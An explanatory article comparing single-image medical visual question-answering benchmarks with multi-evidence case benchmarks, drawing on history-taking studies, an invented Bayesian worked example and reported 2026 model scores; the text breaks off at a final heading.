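# Single-image and multi-evidence benchmarks for medical AI: what each tests of clinical reasoning

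## What does a diagnosis draw on, and what does a benchmark question ask?

Multimodal models are AI systems that take text and images as input and answer in text. Researchers compare their medical abilities using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers and a rule for scoring. Many medical benchmarks, from VQA-RAD onwards, pair one image with one question. Yang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* that physicians rarely diagnose from a single symptom, image finding or laboratory result. They revise their ideas as information comes in and look for the diagnosis that best explains all of it. Some newer benchmarks therefore use whole patient cases and require a diagnosis that fits the history, blood tests, scans and biopsy together.

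Whether either kind of benchmark tests clinical reasoning depends on what such reasoning consists of. Doctors have been trying to measure clinical reasoning since at least the 1940s, and their results don't fully support the case for the newer benchmarks.

### What doctors have to go on

Most diagnoses begin with the history, which is what the patient or a relative reports. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, 2015) lists the current complaint, past illnesses, family and social circumstances, and medicines as parts of the history. The history is the main source on how an illness developed, for example whether the cough came before the weight loss or whether the patient had just started a new drug. The physical examination adds what a clinician can see, hear and feel, such as the patient's colour and posture, a heart murmur or a lump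 in the neck.

Laboratory tests measure substances in blood, urine and other fluids, and identify microbes. They can show that a kidney is leaking protein, though often not why. Imaging (X-ray, ultrasound, CT, MRI, PET) shows where an abnormality is and what shape it has. For brain tumours and many other conditions, it is the only way to see the abnormality without cutting into the body. But a shadow on a lung scan can be an infection, a cancer or an inflammation, and a pathologist may need to examine the tissue under a microscope to tell which. Getting that tissue usually requires a biopsy, which carries risks. Omics, which is large-scale molecular data such as the sequence of a patient's or a tumour's genes, can reveal an inherited mutation that no scan would show.

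Each of these is an evidence type. Ten images from one CT scan count as one evidence type, while a CT slice and a microscope slide count as two.

Doctors use this material to narrow the differential diagnosis, which is the list of conditions that could explain the findings. The condition they settle on after weighing all the evidence is the final diagnosis. The National Academies describe a cycle in which doctors gather information, interpret it, revise the list, and decide whether they have enough information to stop. Once only one or two candidates remain, doctors verify the diagnosis by checking whether the leading candidate explains all the signs, whether it fits the patient's physiology and risk factors, and whether the patient might have two diseases.

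Clinicians can stop gathering evidence before they are certain of a diagnosis. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recount a case from 1983 of a 90-year-old with a new 1.5-centimetre lung nodule. Biopsy was dangerous at that age and cancer was very likely, so the radiation oncologists were comfortable treating the nodule as cancer without a biopsy. Benchmark questions need a correct answer, so benchmarks will tend to leave out such patients.

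### How far the history goes on its own

In a 1992 paper in the *Western Journal of Medicine*, Michael Peterson and four colleagues tried to measure how much the history, the examination and laboratory tests each contribute to a diagnosis. They followed 80 medical outpatients with new or previously undiagnosed conditions. After each step, internists wrote down their differential diagnosis and their confidence in each candidate. The history led to the final diagnosis in 61 patients (76%), the examination in 10 (12%) and the laboratory tests in 9 (11%). The internists' confidence in the correct diagnosis, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose from 7.1 after the history to 8.2 after the examination and 9.3 after the tests.

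Three quarters of the diagnoses came from a conversation with the patient, which counts against the view that diagnosis generally means combining many sources. But an internist whose confidence is 7.1 out of 10 is still considering other diagnoses, and Peterson's group found that the later steps were important for excluding them. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* similarly reports that the examination and quick laboratory tests did little to generate correct hypotheses and more to eliminate wrong ones.

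Peterson's figures show that tests alone raised physicians' confidence from 8.2 to 9.3, or about 13%. *MEDSYN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark made from published hospital cases, cites Peterson for a higher figure, stating that diagnostic investigations such as imaging and microscopy raise confidence by over 30%. That is too high for the tests alone. Confidence rose 31% in total, from 7.1 to 9.3, but half of that rise came from the physical examination, which *MEDSYN* groups with the history as text.

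Peterson's study repeated the design of an English one, *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (Hampton, Harrison and colleagues, 1975). In the English study, the referral letter and history were enough to diagnose 66 of 80 new outpatients. The physical examination was useful in seven more, and laboratory investigations, which included X-rays, were useful in the last seven. In one of those last seven patients, the history and examination suggested a peptic ulcer, but the barium X-ray was normal and the eventual diagnosis was depression.

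In *A History of Patient History-Taking*, Zander (2022) collected six studies of this kind, starting with Robert Platt's record of 100 of his own patients in 1947. The history settled between 56% and 88% of diagnoses, with an average of about 76%. These results are fairly consistent, but there are two reasons to be careful with them.

In these studies, the history always came before the blood tests, so it was credited with any diagnosis that other evidence could also have supported.

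The other is the choice of patients. Hampton and colleagues warned against extrapolating beyond non-urgent referrals to a general clinic, and a more recent trial suggests they were right. Vrijsen, ten Berg and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of a Standardized Pre-visit Laboratory Testing Panel*, studied 594 people whom their family doctors had referred to a Dutch university hospital. The doctor's diagnosis on the first day matched the final one in 14% of patients under usual care, and in 24% when a standard set of blood and urine results was ready before the visit. The median time to a final diagnosis was 35 days in both groups. The study did not isolate the history as Peterson's did, so the 14% and the 76% are not directly comparable. But the gap is so wide that the mix of patients probably explains a good part of it, since university hospitals see harder cases. The case for testing how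 well a model combines evidence is therefore much stronger for patients who are hard to diagnose than for ordinary ones.

### An invented case in numbers

A worked example shows how evidence narrows a list. The patient and all the probabilities below are invented.

A doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to have granulomatosis with polyangiitis, tuberculosis or metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread from elsewhere). In granulomatosis with polyangiitis, the immune system inflames small and medium-sized blood vessels. A CT scan shows nodules in the lungs, which would appear in 50% of patients with granulomatosis with polyangiitis, 50% with tuberculosis and 20% with metastatic cancer. A blood test then comes back positive for PR3-ANCA, an antibody typical of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, as it would for 85%, 5% and 3% of these patients respectively. Finally, a biopsy shows an appearance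 that would be found in 60%, 20% and 1% of them.

Bayes' theorem gives the rule for updating:

P(disease | finding) = P(finding | disease) × P(disease) ÷ the sum of that product over every disease on the list

For the CT scan, the three products are 0.5 × 1/3, 0.5 × 1/3 and 0.2 × 1/3, which add up to 0.4. Dividing each by 0.4 gives 0.42, 0.42 and 0.17. These become the starting probabilities for the blood test, and so on.

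| After | Granulomatosis with polyangiitis | Tuberculosis | Metastatic cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| CT scan | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Blood test | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Biopsy | 0.98 | 0.02 | under 0.001 |

The CT scan makes cancer less likely but cannot separate the other two. The blood test changes the probabilities the most. The biopsy then raises the probability of granulomatosis with polyangiitis from 0.93 to 0.98, which cuts the chance of being wrong from about 7% to about 2%. About four fifths of that 7% was tuberculosis, and treatment for granulomatosis with polyangiitis suppresses the immune system, which is dangerous for somebody with untreated tuberculosis. Peterson's internists, whose confidence rose from 8.2 to 9.3, may have gained the same sort of protection.

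The multiplication is only valid if the findings are independent given the disease. Among patients who all have granulomatosis with polyangiitis, those with lung nodules must be just as likely as those without them to have a positive blood test or a typical biopsy. Real findings often violate this. For example, a biopsy taken from a nodule depends on there being a nodule, so the method counts part of the evidence twice. The method also assumes that the true disease is on the list. If the patient has a fungal infection, which is not on the list, the three probabilities will still add up to 1.

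### How a benchmark scores an answer

A benchmark can present this patient's case to a model in two ways. One is a multiple-choice question, in which the model picks from one correct option and a few wrong ones, called distractors. Its score is its accuracy, the percentage of questions it gets right. Marking is easy and leaves little room for dispute. The drawback is that the model is given a list of answers to consider, which a patient doesn't provide.

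Multiple-choice scores are meaningful only relative to chance level, the average score from blind guessing, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. Guessing scores vary more on small benchmarks. On 100 four-option questions, blind guessing will usually score between 17% and 33%, so a model that scores 30% may only be guessing. If careless wording lets a model rule out two of the four options without any medical knowledge, guessing between the remaining two will score 50% on average, although the official chance level is still 25%.

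In the open format, the model writes its own answer, and a person or, increasingly, another model judges whether it matches the correct diagnosis. Chen and colleagues ask for a ranked differential diagnosis, which GPT-5 marks from 0 to 5. The coverage rate is the share of cases that score 4 or more, meaning that the list contains the correct condition or something very close to it. Yang and colleagues have two judge models mark each diagnosis as 0 (wrong), 1 (partly correct) or 2 (fully correct). Blind guessing earns close to nothing in this format, but a model can improve its chances of including the right condition by giving a longer differential. Partial credit can also overstate the clinical usefulness of a model that names only the right family of diseases, since the right drug may depend on the exact disease. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a GPT-5 judge may favour models whose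 writing resembles its own.

### When does a question require integration?

A question requires a model to combine evidence only if no single piece is enough to answer it or, for a multiple-choice question, to pick the correct option. A question can therefore include several kinds of evidence without requiring the model to combine them.

The invented case fails this standard. Starting from equal odds, the blood test alone puts granulomatosis with polyangiitis (GPA) at 0.91, and the biopsy alone puts it at 0.74. A model that used only the blood result would choose correctly and score the same as one that weighed all three findings. A question that requires integration needs different numbers. Suppose the CT finding had a probability of 0.5 in GPA and tuberculosis but 0.02 in cancer, and a different blood test had a probability of 0.6 of being positive in GPA and cancer but 0.03 in tuberculosis.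 Either result alone would leave two diseases tied at 0.49, but together they would put GPA at 0.92.

The blood test can also dominate under real criteria, not just with invented numbers. Rheumatologists classify granulomatosis with polyangiitis by a points system that dates from 2022. In *Clinical Significance of Overlap Syndrome of Histologically Confirmed Lupus Nephritis*, which applied the system to patients with another disease, a positive PR3-ANCA test earns 5 points, while lung nodules and a granuloma on biopsy earn 2 each. The threshold is 5, according to *Overlap Syndrome of Primary Sjögren Syndrome with Antineutrophil Cytoplasmic Antibody (ANCA)-Associated Vasculitis*, so a positive blood test can reach it alone. But before counting any points, the doctor must have evidence of vasculitis (inflamed vessels) in small or medium-sized vessels and must have excluded diseases that mimic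 it. Much of the work of combining evidence happens at that stage, and a question that offers three ready-made options leaves less of it for the model to do.

The patient's history is also evidence, and it may be the piece most likely to let a model answer a question without using the rest. *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* describes what is in effect Peterson's experiment, with ChatGPT in place of the internists, on 30 written cases. The model named the correct diagnosis in 23 cases (77%, almost exactly Peterson's figure) from the history alone, and in 28 with all the information. Adding a scan and a biopsy to those 23 cases would not have made them tests of integration, because the model could reach the answer without combining the history with anything else.

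## How are single-image medical questions made, and what do they test?

Most of the older medical benchmarks leave out the patient's history, so a model can't answer from it. *MedReaMM* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the clinical information that published benchmarks supply with their images, and lists "None" for VQA-RAD, SLAKE, PathVQA, PMC-VQA, OmniMedVQA and GMAI-MMBench. In these benchmarks, the model gets an image and a short question to answer, a task called visual question answering (VQA). What a good score means depends a lot on who wrote the questions and what material they were based on.

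### VQA-RAD: questions from clinicians

Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018), in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*, built VQA-RAD from MedPix, an open archive of radiology teaching cases. They picked 315 images: 104 single slices from head CT or MRI scans, 107 chest X-rays and 104 slices from abdominal CT scans. Each image came from a different patient and had to be sharp and free of arrows, with a caption describing at least one structure.

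Fifteen volunteer clinical trainees wrote the questions between December 2017 and April 2018. For their first 20 images, they wrote questions they would naturally ask a colleague, as long as the image alone was enough to answer them and each had a single correct answer. The trainees could check their own reading of the image against its caption. For the next 20 images, they reworded another volunteer's questions, once freely and once to fit a template. This produced 3,515 questions, made up of 1,515 originals, 733 free rewordings and 1,267 template versions.

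The questions are typically five to seven words long and usually have one-word answers. About half of the answers are "yes" or "no". Roughly a third of the original questions ask whether something is present in the image, and only 15 ask for a count.

A typical single-image question is "Is the heart enlarged?" To answer it, a model must find the heart on a chest X-ray and judge its size relative to the chest. A harder question is "What are the hyperdense lesions noted at the edges of the aorta?" The answer is calcified atherosclerosis, and the model must recognise that bright spots in the wall of a large artery are calcium. Radiologists do both tasks every day, and neither requires any knowledge of the patient.

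Models did poorly on these questions in 2018. The best accuracy on questions with a limited choice of answers was 60.6%, compared with 48.9% for always answering "no". The best accuracy on open questions was 25.4%. A model trained only on everyday photographs answered many of the open questions with "face", "clock" or "banana". Wording also affected the answers. One model correctly answered "yes" to "Is the heart enlarged?" but "no" to "Is cardiomegaly present?", which means the same thing.

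Lau and colleagues started with one image and one question because the field was new. They noted that modern scans often come as stacks of images and that useful tools would have to handle them. The whole dataset took 60 hours of specialists' time.

### VQA-Med: questions from templates

VQA-Med is a contest within ImageCLEF, a campaign that sets shared image-analysis tasks for research teams. *Overview of ImageCLEF 2018 Medical Domain Visual Question Answering Task* (Hasan, Ling and colleagues, 2018) describes the pilot edition, whose organisers generated questions automatically from captions in journal articles. Lau and colleagues wrote that many of these questions were so artificial that a person could not work out what they meant.

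Ben Abacha, Hasan and colleagues (2019) based the wording of the questions in the 2019 edition of *VQA-Med* on VQA-RAD. They selected patterns from the hundreds of questions that VQA-RAD's trainees had asked and filled them in with the information that MedPix stores with each image. This produced 15,292 questions about 4,200 images, in four categories. Modality questions ask what kind of imaging produced the picture, and have 36 possible answers besides yes and no. Plane questions ask which direction the body is shown from (16 answers), and organ system questions ask which part of the body is shown (10 answers). Abnormality questions ask what is wrong, and their answers are open-ended.

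One modality question is "is this a t1 weighted, t2 weighted, or flair image?" These are MRI settings. Fluid looks dark on a T1 image and bright on a T2 image, and a FLAIR image resembles T2 with the signal from free fluid suppressed. Answering requires knowledge of how the scanner renders fluid, but not detecting any disease. "What is the primary abnormality in the image?" is much closer to a radiologist's work, because it requires finding the problem and naming it.

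Ben Abacha and colleagues allowed only questions that were about a single element and answerable from the image. They left questions such as "Is this modality safe for pregnant women?" for later editions. They also kept only MedPix cases that doctors had diagnosed from the image. This is a sensible way to get reliable answers, but it excludes patients whose scans left the diagnosis open.

Seventeen teams took part, and the winning system scored 62.4% overall. The 500 test questions were split evenly among four categories, and the system scored about 81% on modality, 77% on plane, 74% on organ system and 18% on abnormality. Most of its marks therefore came from identifying the type of picture. Its abnormality score was low partly because an answer counted only if it matched the reference answer word for word, and there are many ways to describe an abnormality.

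Before the contest, a medical doctor and a radiologist checked the test answers and corrected 15 of them. Eight of the corrections were to abnormality questions, where the doctors mainly replaced a diagnosis with the problem visible in the image. The automatic method had presented the patient's eventual diagnosis as something the image showed. Some such answers remain in the test set. For one question about what abnormality is visible, the answer key lists both "nodular opacity on the left" and metastatic melanoma. A trained reader can see the opacity but would normally need a biopsy or a history of the disease to call it melanoma. Ben Abacha and colleagues expected a similar error rate in the training and validation questions, which the two doctors did not check.

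ImageCLEF (2020) announced a harder contest for 2021, with 500 test images and questions only about abnormalities, such as "what is most alarming about this ultrasound image?"

### PMC-VQA: questions from captions

Clinicians only have time to write a limited number of questions, and in 2023 developers wanted far more than a few thousand to train models on. *PMC-VQA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to write them automatically. The source material was about 381,000 figures and their captions from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. ChatGPT was given each caption without the image and asked for five multiple-choice questions that the caption could answer. This produced 1,497,808 questions.

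Many of the questions did not test image reading. Some needed only general knowledge, for example "which type of MRI sequence shows high signal in the marrow edema?" To find these, Zhang and colleagues split the questions into two halves, trained a text-only language model on each half and tested it on the other. The model attempted every question five times, with the options reordered each time. They removed any question it answered correctly at least three times, which left 848,433 questions.

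The filter removed 43% of the questions, and luck accounts for only a small part of the removals, since a model that guesses blindly among four options will be right at least three times out of five only about 10% of the time. But if the model can rule out two options and guesses between the others, it will be right three or more times on half of such questions, assuming the attempts are independent, and the other half will stay in the dataset.

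Other questions could be answered from the caption but not from the image, such as "How many patients were classified into the middle stage?" Zhang and colleagues labelled 2,192 questions by hand as answerable from the image or not, then trained a classifier on most of them and tested it on the rest, where it was right 82% of the time. After the classifier had filtered the whole collection, 226,946 questions about 149,075 images remained, about 15% of the questions ChatGPT had written.

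PMC-VQA has a test set of 50,000 questions, some of which were checked by hand to produce a clean set of 2,000. The checks covered whether the question could be answered from the image, whether the distractors were hard enough and whether the image quality was good enough. The paper estimates that over 80% of the questions could be kept, which suggests that up to a fifth of the unchecked ones are flawed. A review, *Vision Language Models in Medicine* (2025), mistakenly calls PMC-VQA's questions and answers "expert-authored".

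One of the better questions is "How many jets of mitral regurgitation are seen in images B-E?" The figure shows ultrasound images of a leaking heart valve, and the model must find the right panels and count the streams of blood flowing backward. An easier question, "What type of radiographs are shown in the image?", only requires the model to recognise a side view of the pelvis.

### What a caption leaves to ask

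Zhang and colleagues print five captions next to the questions that ChatGPT made from them, and the captions usually contain clinical detail that the questions don't test. One caption describes an MRI scan with bright areas on both sides of the basal ganglia, deep in the brain, and attributes them to mineral deposits, but the question asks only for the name of the imaging technique. Another describes pelvic X-rays from before and after an operation, and the question doesn't ask about the change. A third grades the disease in each of one patient's coronary arteries, imaged by both MRI and CT, while the question asks which arteries the figure shows.

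The answer key to that last question is also wrong. According to the caption, the left circumflex artery is at the top and the right coronary artery is at the bottom, but the key puts the left anterior descending artery at the top. None of the four options gives the right pair in the right order.

Five examples are too few to generalise from, but they fit the finding by Zhang and colleagues that the answers in PMC-VQA are mainly positions, types of imaging and parts of the body. The method makes such answers likely, because ChatGPT could ask only about what a caption stated, and the filters then favoured facts that anyone could confirm from the picture alone. A picture is nearly always enough to confirm the type of scan, but often not the cause of a bright area.

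Captions have other limits as a source of answers. Authors write them to point out what matters for the article and rarely list the structures that look normal, so a question writer who has only the caption can't safely ask whether anything else is wrong. Authors also know how the case ended. They may call a lymph node malignant because of a tissue sample, and a model given a question based on that caption would then have to see in the image what the author learned from the sample. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that articles tend to show typical cases and the clearest slices, often with arrows, which makes the images easier to read than those in a clinic.

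### Four more sets, and the difference between broad and combined

SLAKE contains 642 images and 14,028 questions in English and Chinese. According to *Medical Visual Question Answering* (2021), doctors chose from prepared questions or rewrote them. Many of the questions are very simple, such as "Does the picture contain liver?" (from the copy of the dataset on Hugging Face). SLAKE also includes 5,232 medical facts, according to *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024), so some questions ask about things like the function of an organ. To answer these, a model has to combine the image with textbook knowledge, but the image is still its only evidence about the patient.

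In *PathVQA* (2020), He, Zhang and Mou used software to turn captions from pathology textbooks and online libraries into 32,799 questions about 4,998 images, then checked each question by hand. According to a later description of the dataset, *Pathological Visual Question Answering* (2020), half are yes/no questions and 114 (0.3%) begin with "why".

Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) built *OmniMedVQA* from 73 classification datasets, which are collections of images that each carry a label such as the name of a disease. They wrote question templates for the datasets, then had GPT-3.5 vary the wording and write the wrong answer options. Diagnosis accounts for 57% of the questions, and another 31% ask only for the type of imaging or the part of the body. GMAI-MMBench applies the same approach to 284 datasets and has about 26,000 questions. Some of these concern a marked region instead of the whole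 image (*Baichuan-Omni-1.5 Technical Report*, 2025).

| Benchmark | Questions | Kinds of image | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 3,515 | 3 | Clinical trainees, with captions as a check |
| VQA-Med 2019 | 15,292 | 8 | Information stored with MedPix images |
| SLAKE | 14,028 | 3 | Doctors |
| PathVQA | 32,799 | Pathology only | Captions |
| PMC-VQA | 226,946 | Mixed, 80% radiology | Captions |
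| OmniMedVQA | 127,995 | 12 | Labels in 73 image datasets |
| GMAI-MMBench | About 26,000 | 38 | 284 public and hospital datasets |

GMAI-MMBench covers 38 kinds of image, but each question is about only one image. A model may answer a question about one patient's CT scan and then another about a different patient's microscope slide, and the benchmark averages the results. The model never has to compare a scan and a slide from the same patient, so it could get full marks without relating findings from different images. Adding more kinds of image would make the test broader but wouldn't change this.

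### What the format excludes

One outpatient in the 1975 English study had a suspected peptic ulcer that turned out to be depression. As a single-image question, this case becomes "Is this X-ray normal?", with the answer "yes". The case was difficult for the doctor because the X-ray contradicted the patient's history, which the question leaves out.

Single-image questions also leave out the weighing of one test against another. In the invented case of the patient with lung nodules, the CT scan fit granulomatosis with polyangiitis and tuberculosis equally well. A question writer could use the final diagnosis as the answer, but then a model that prefers tuberculosis would be marked wrong even though it read the scan perfectly. Or the writer could drop the case, as the VQA-Med organisers did whenever the diagnosis hadn't come from the image.

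VQA-RAD cannot test change over time, because it has one image per patient. Doctors worry far more about a lung nodule that has doubled in size since last year than about one that hasn't changed. PMC-VQA is a partial exception, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept figures with several panels. They list "What is the difference..." among the ways its questions begin, so some questions require a comparison within a figure.

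Finally, these questions don't test whether a model can recognize when the evidence is insufficient. Lau and colleagues required that every question be answerable from the image alone, so "I can't tell from this, do a biopsy" is never the right answer, and a model isn't penalized for always committing to an answer.

I would be wrong to count any of this as sloppy design.

Questions with indisputable answers have to exclude these situations, and the datasets' creators wanted to test image reading quickly and objectively. Software can mark thousands of one-word answers in seconds. A wrong answer to "Is the heart enlarged?" is also easier to interpret than a wrong diagnosis in a complicated case, because the model could have gone wrong in fewer places. Hu and colleagues defend their simple questions by arguing that they cover abilities that broader medical uses depend on. That seems right, but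 it doesn't make the scores evidence of clinical reasoning.

### Scores in 2026

In *InfiMed2*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models on the checked PMC-VQA questions, on OmniMedVQA, and on MedXpertQA, a set of exam questions that come with some information about the patient. Every model received the same prompts and had its built-in "thinking" switched off. The table shows the percentage of questions that some of the models answered correctly. "4B" and "27B" are model sizes in billions of parameters, and InfiMed2 is also the name of the team's own medical model.

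| Model | PMC-VQA | OmniMedVQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4 | 84.6 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 71.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.2 | 81.6 | 69.4 |
| InfiMed2-4B | 65.8 | 90.8 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64.3 | 90.6 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 60.2 | 82.5 | 34.8 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 47.8 | 69.4 | 28.4 |

PMC-VQA still separates weak models from good ones, but it barely separates the good ones. Gemini 3 Pro beats the small Qwen3.5-4B by 10 points on PMC-VQA and by 40 on MedXpertQA. With 2,000 questions, the margin of error on a score near 67% is about two points either way, so GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and InfiMed2-4B are close to a tie. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the original captions instead of the images, it scored 89.3%. That is a rough guide to the highest achievable score, so these models still have room to improve.

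On OmniMedVQA, InfiMed2-4B beats GPT-5 by 14 points, although it is 25 points behind on the exam questions. GPT-5 may have scored lower because its thinking was switched off. Another likely reason is that Zhu and colleagues used OmniMedVQA and PMC-VQA for part of InfiMed2-4B's training. D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues (2026) point out in *MMBU* that developers often train medical models on the training portions of established benchmarks, so good results may overstate how well the models read unfamiliar images.

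Zhu and colleagues trained copies of the same 4B model on 20,000 PMC-VQA questions, one with only the short answers and another with explanations. The short-answer copy scored 65.7% on PMC-VQA, against 59.2% for the copy with explanations, and came within two points of GPT-5. On MedXpertQA, it scored lower than the copy with explanations, 31.3% against 35.0%. So training can raise the score on single-image questions while lowering it on questions that need more reasoning. This won't hold for every training mix. In *OctoMed*, Ossowski, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model on a broader collection and found that reasoning before answering raised its PMC-VQA score from 34% to 49%.

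The answer format matters at least as much as the choice of model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 49.7% on PMC-VQA in Ossowski and colleagues' multiple-choice test, but 28.4% when Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Failure Cascades*, had it answer in its own words. On the 2021 VQA-Med questions, which are all about abnormalities, none of the 18 small and medium-sized models they tested (up to 34 billion parameters) scored above 12%. It is hard to know how much of these low scores is due to misreading the images. If the expected answer is "metastatic melanoma" and the model describes a nodule on the left, the model may have read the image correctly.

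VQA-RAD has a different problem: it is small. Zhang and colleagues' model scored 86.8% on its limited-choice questions in 2023, against 84.0% for the best earlier system, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 80.4% to 95.5%. The official training-test split also leaks, as *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) notes when explaining why it uses a different one. Lau and colleagues drew the test questions at random from a pool with about ten questions per image and left the rest for training. A model can therefore be trained on an image that is also in the test set, and even on a template version of the same question.

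D'Cunha and colleagues found that models still make many errors when reading images. They built a new test from 410 datasets, avoiding those that developers often use to train medical models, and ran 21 models on it, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Error rates were high across all models and tasks, especially when a model had to mark the location of an object in the image.

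## How many of these questions can be answered without the image?

A benchmark score counts every right answer, including those a model would have reached without the image. To find out how many there are, researchers run a text-only control, asking the same questions without the images and comparing the scores. PMC-VQA used a similar check to filter its questions.

Many evaluations don't test models without the images. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested five models on 298 radiology questions, all of which came with some text. It had no text-only control, so its scores don't show how much the images contributed beyond the text.

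### Taking the image away

In 2025, researchers stress-tested leading models on quiz questions from two medical journals. The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) runs an Image Challenge, in which readers see a picture and choose one of five answers. The quizzes in *JAMA* rely more on a written description of the patient. The researchers gave the models 743 NEJM questions and 1,141 JAMA questions, with and without their images. The table shows the percentage each model got right.

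| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, text only | JAMA, with image | JAMA, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |

GPT-5 lost less than 4 points on JAMA when the images were removed, so its JAMA score is poor evidence that it can read images. The doctors in Hampton's and Peterson's studies could also usually make the diagnosis from the history, so a model that reaches 83% from good written cases may be reasoning as they did.

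The team also asked clinicians to rate how much reasoning and how much image reading several benchmarks require. The clinicians judged JAMA's questions to need substantial reasoning but to be mostly solvable from the text. They rated VQA-RAD and PMC-VQA as dependent on the image but requiring little reasoning, and OmniMedVQA as low on both.

For a stricter test, the team hand-picked 175 NEJM questions that depend on the image. The examples they print consist only of "What is the diagnosis?" and five options, so a model that can't see the image should get about 20% right by guessing, or 35 questions. Without the image, GPT-5 and o3 each got 66 right (37.7%), a gap that chance would almost never produce. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.1% and o4-mini 33.7%.

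GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it usually refused to answer and asked for the image. A doctor would want a model to do this, but the refusals make the control harder to interpret. On the full set of NEJM questions, GPT-4o lost 30 points without images, far more than any other model in the table. Ranking the models' use of images by the size of this drop would put GPT-4o first, although its scores with images were the lowest of the five.

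### The other options as a clue

If the whole question is "What is the diagnosis?", a model without the image can use only the list of options. The team therefore changed the list in several ways.

In the first test, shuffling the answer options lowered GPT-5's text-only score on the 175 questions from 37.7% to 32.0%. o3's score fell to 31.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 33.1%, while o4-mini's stayed the same. GPT-5's drop amounts to ten questions, and some of that could be noise. Even if the whole drop is real, the order of the options accounts for only about a third of GPT-5's advantage over chance, so the rest must come from the content of the options.

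Next, the team replaced the wrong options one by one with other plausible diagnoses, keeping the correct answer. GPT-5's scores changed as follows.

| Wrong options replaced | Text only (%) | With image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.7 | 66.3 |
| 1 | 33.1 | 69.7 |
| 2 | 29.2 | 73.7 |
| 3 | 24.3 | 86.3 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 90.9 |

Once all four original distractors had been replaced, GPT-5's accuracy fell to chance. The other models that answered without images also ended between 17% and 20%. The correct answer was still among the options. If GPT-5 had picked dermatomyositis (a disease of muscle and skin) just because it is a common quiz answer, it should have kept picking it, unless the new distractors were equally common answers. More likely, GPT-5 inferred the answer from the original set of options.

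For example, suppose the options for a question about an X-ray are left pneumothorax (air around the left lung), right pneumothorax, left pleural effusion (fluid around the left lung) and left rib fracture. The question writer probably started with the right answer and varied it. Left pneumothorax shares its side with two of the other options and its condition with the third, so a student who is good at exams would choose it without looking at the X-ray. The clue would disappear if the other three options were unrelated diseases.

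Memorisation would produce the same results. The NEJM quizzes are public, and a model that saw one in training might recognise its five options as a set. The options are all it could recognise when every question has the same wording. Replacing the distractors removes both a memorised set and any pattern in the options, so this test can't show which one a model used.

With images, accuracy rose to 91%. The team suggests that models rely more on the image once the textual clues weaken. A simpler explanation is that the new distractors were easier to rule out. Journal editors choose distractors that could fit the image, but a replacement that fits the text may not match the image at all.

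Another version replaced one distractor with "unknown", which is the appropriate answer when there is no image. Even so, GPT-5 chose the original diagnosis more often, rising from 37.7% to 42.9%, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro, rising from 37.1% to 45.7%. o3's score fell slightly. Most of the scores probably rose because models that don't choose "unknown" have only four real options to guess from.

### Changing the picture or the question

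The team next kept each question and its options but replaced the image with one showing a disease listed among the wrong options, which made that disease the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% on the original images to 51.7% on the substitutes. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80.8% to 47.5%, o3 from 76.7% to 52.5% and o4-mini from 71.7% to 37.5%, while GPT-4o rose from 36.7% to 41.7%. The team concludes that the top models depend on learned associations between images and answers instead of understanding the images.

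The substitute images may have been harder to interpret because they came from Google Image Search. The team checked that each one matched its label, but a journal chooses photographs that show a disease well. Without doctors' scores on the same substitutes, it is difficult to tell how much of the drop is due to the models. GPT-5 also still scored 51.7%, far above 20%, so the new images must have influenced many of its answers.

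The wrong answers would help to settle this. A model that relies on memory should keep giving the original answer after the swap, while a model that misreads the new image could choose any option. The team prints five models' answers to three questions with three swaps each, which is too few questions to generalise from. Of the 45 answers, 18 are correct, 12 repeat the original diagnosis and 15 are some other disease. If the 27 errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options, about 7 would have repeated the original diagnosis, so there is some sign of memory or habit. But misreading is at least as common. When the team replaced an image of a Chiari malformation (part of the brain sits too low in the skull) with one of a brain aneurysm, all five models answered "Paget disease", a bone disorder.

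ProbMed, which Yan, He and colleagues released in 2024, pairs a question about something an image shows with a question about something the same image doesn't show. A model must answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. A model that always says "yes" gets half of the individual questions right but none of the pairs, while random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs right on average. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini Pro did worse than random guessing on the more specialised diagnostic questions. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but pairing is still an easy way to expose a model that favours one answer. VQA-RAD doesn't pair its yes/no questions this way.

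### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

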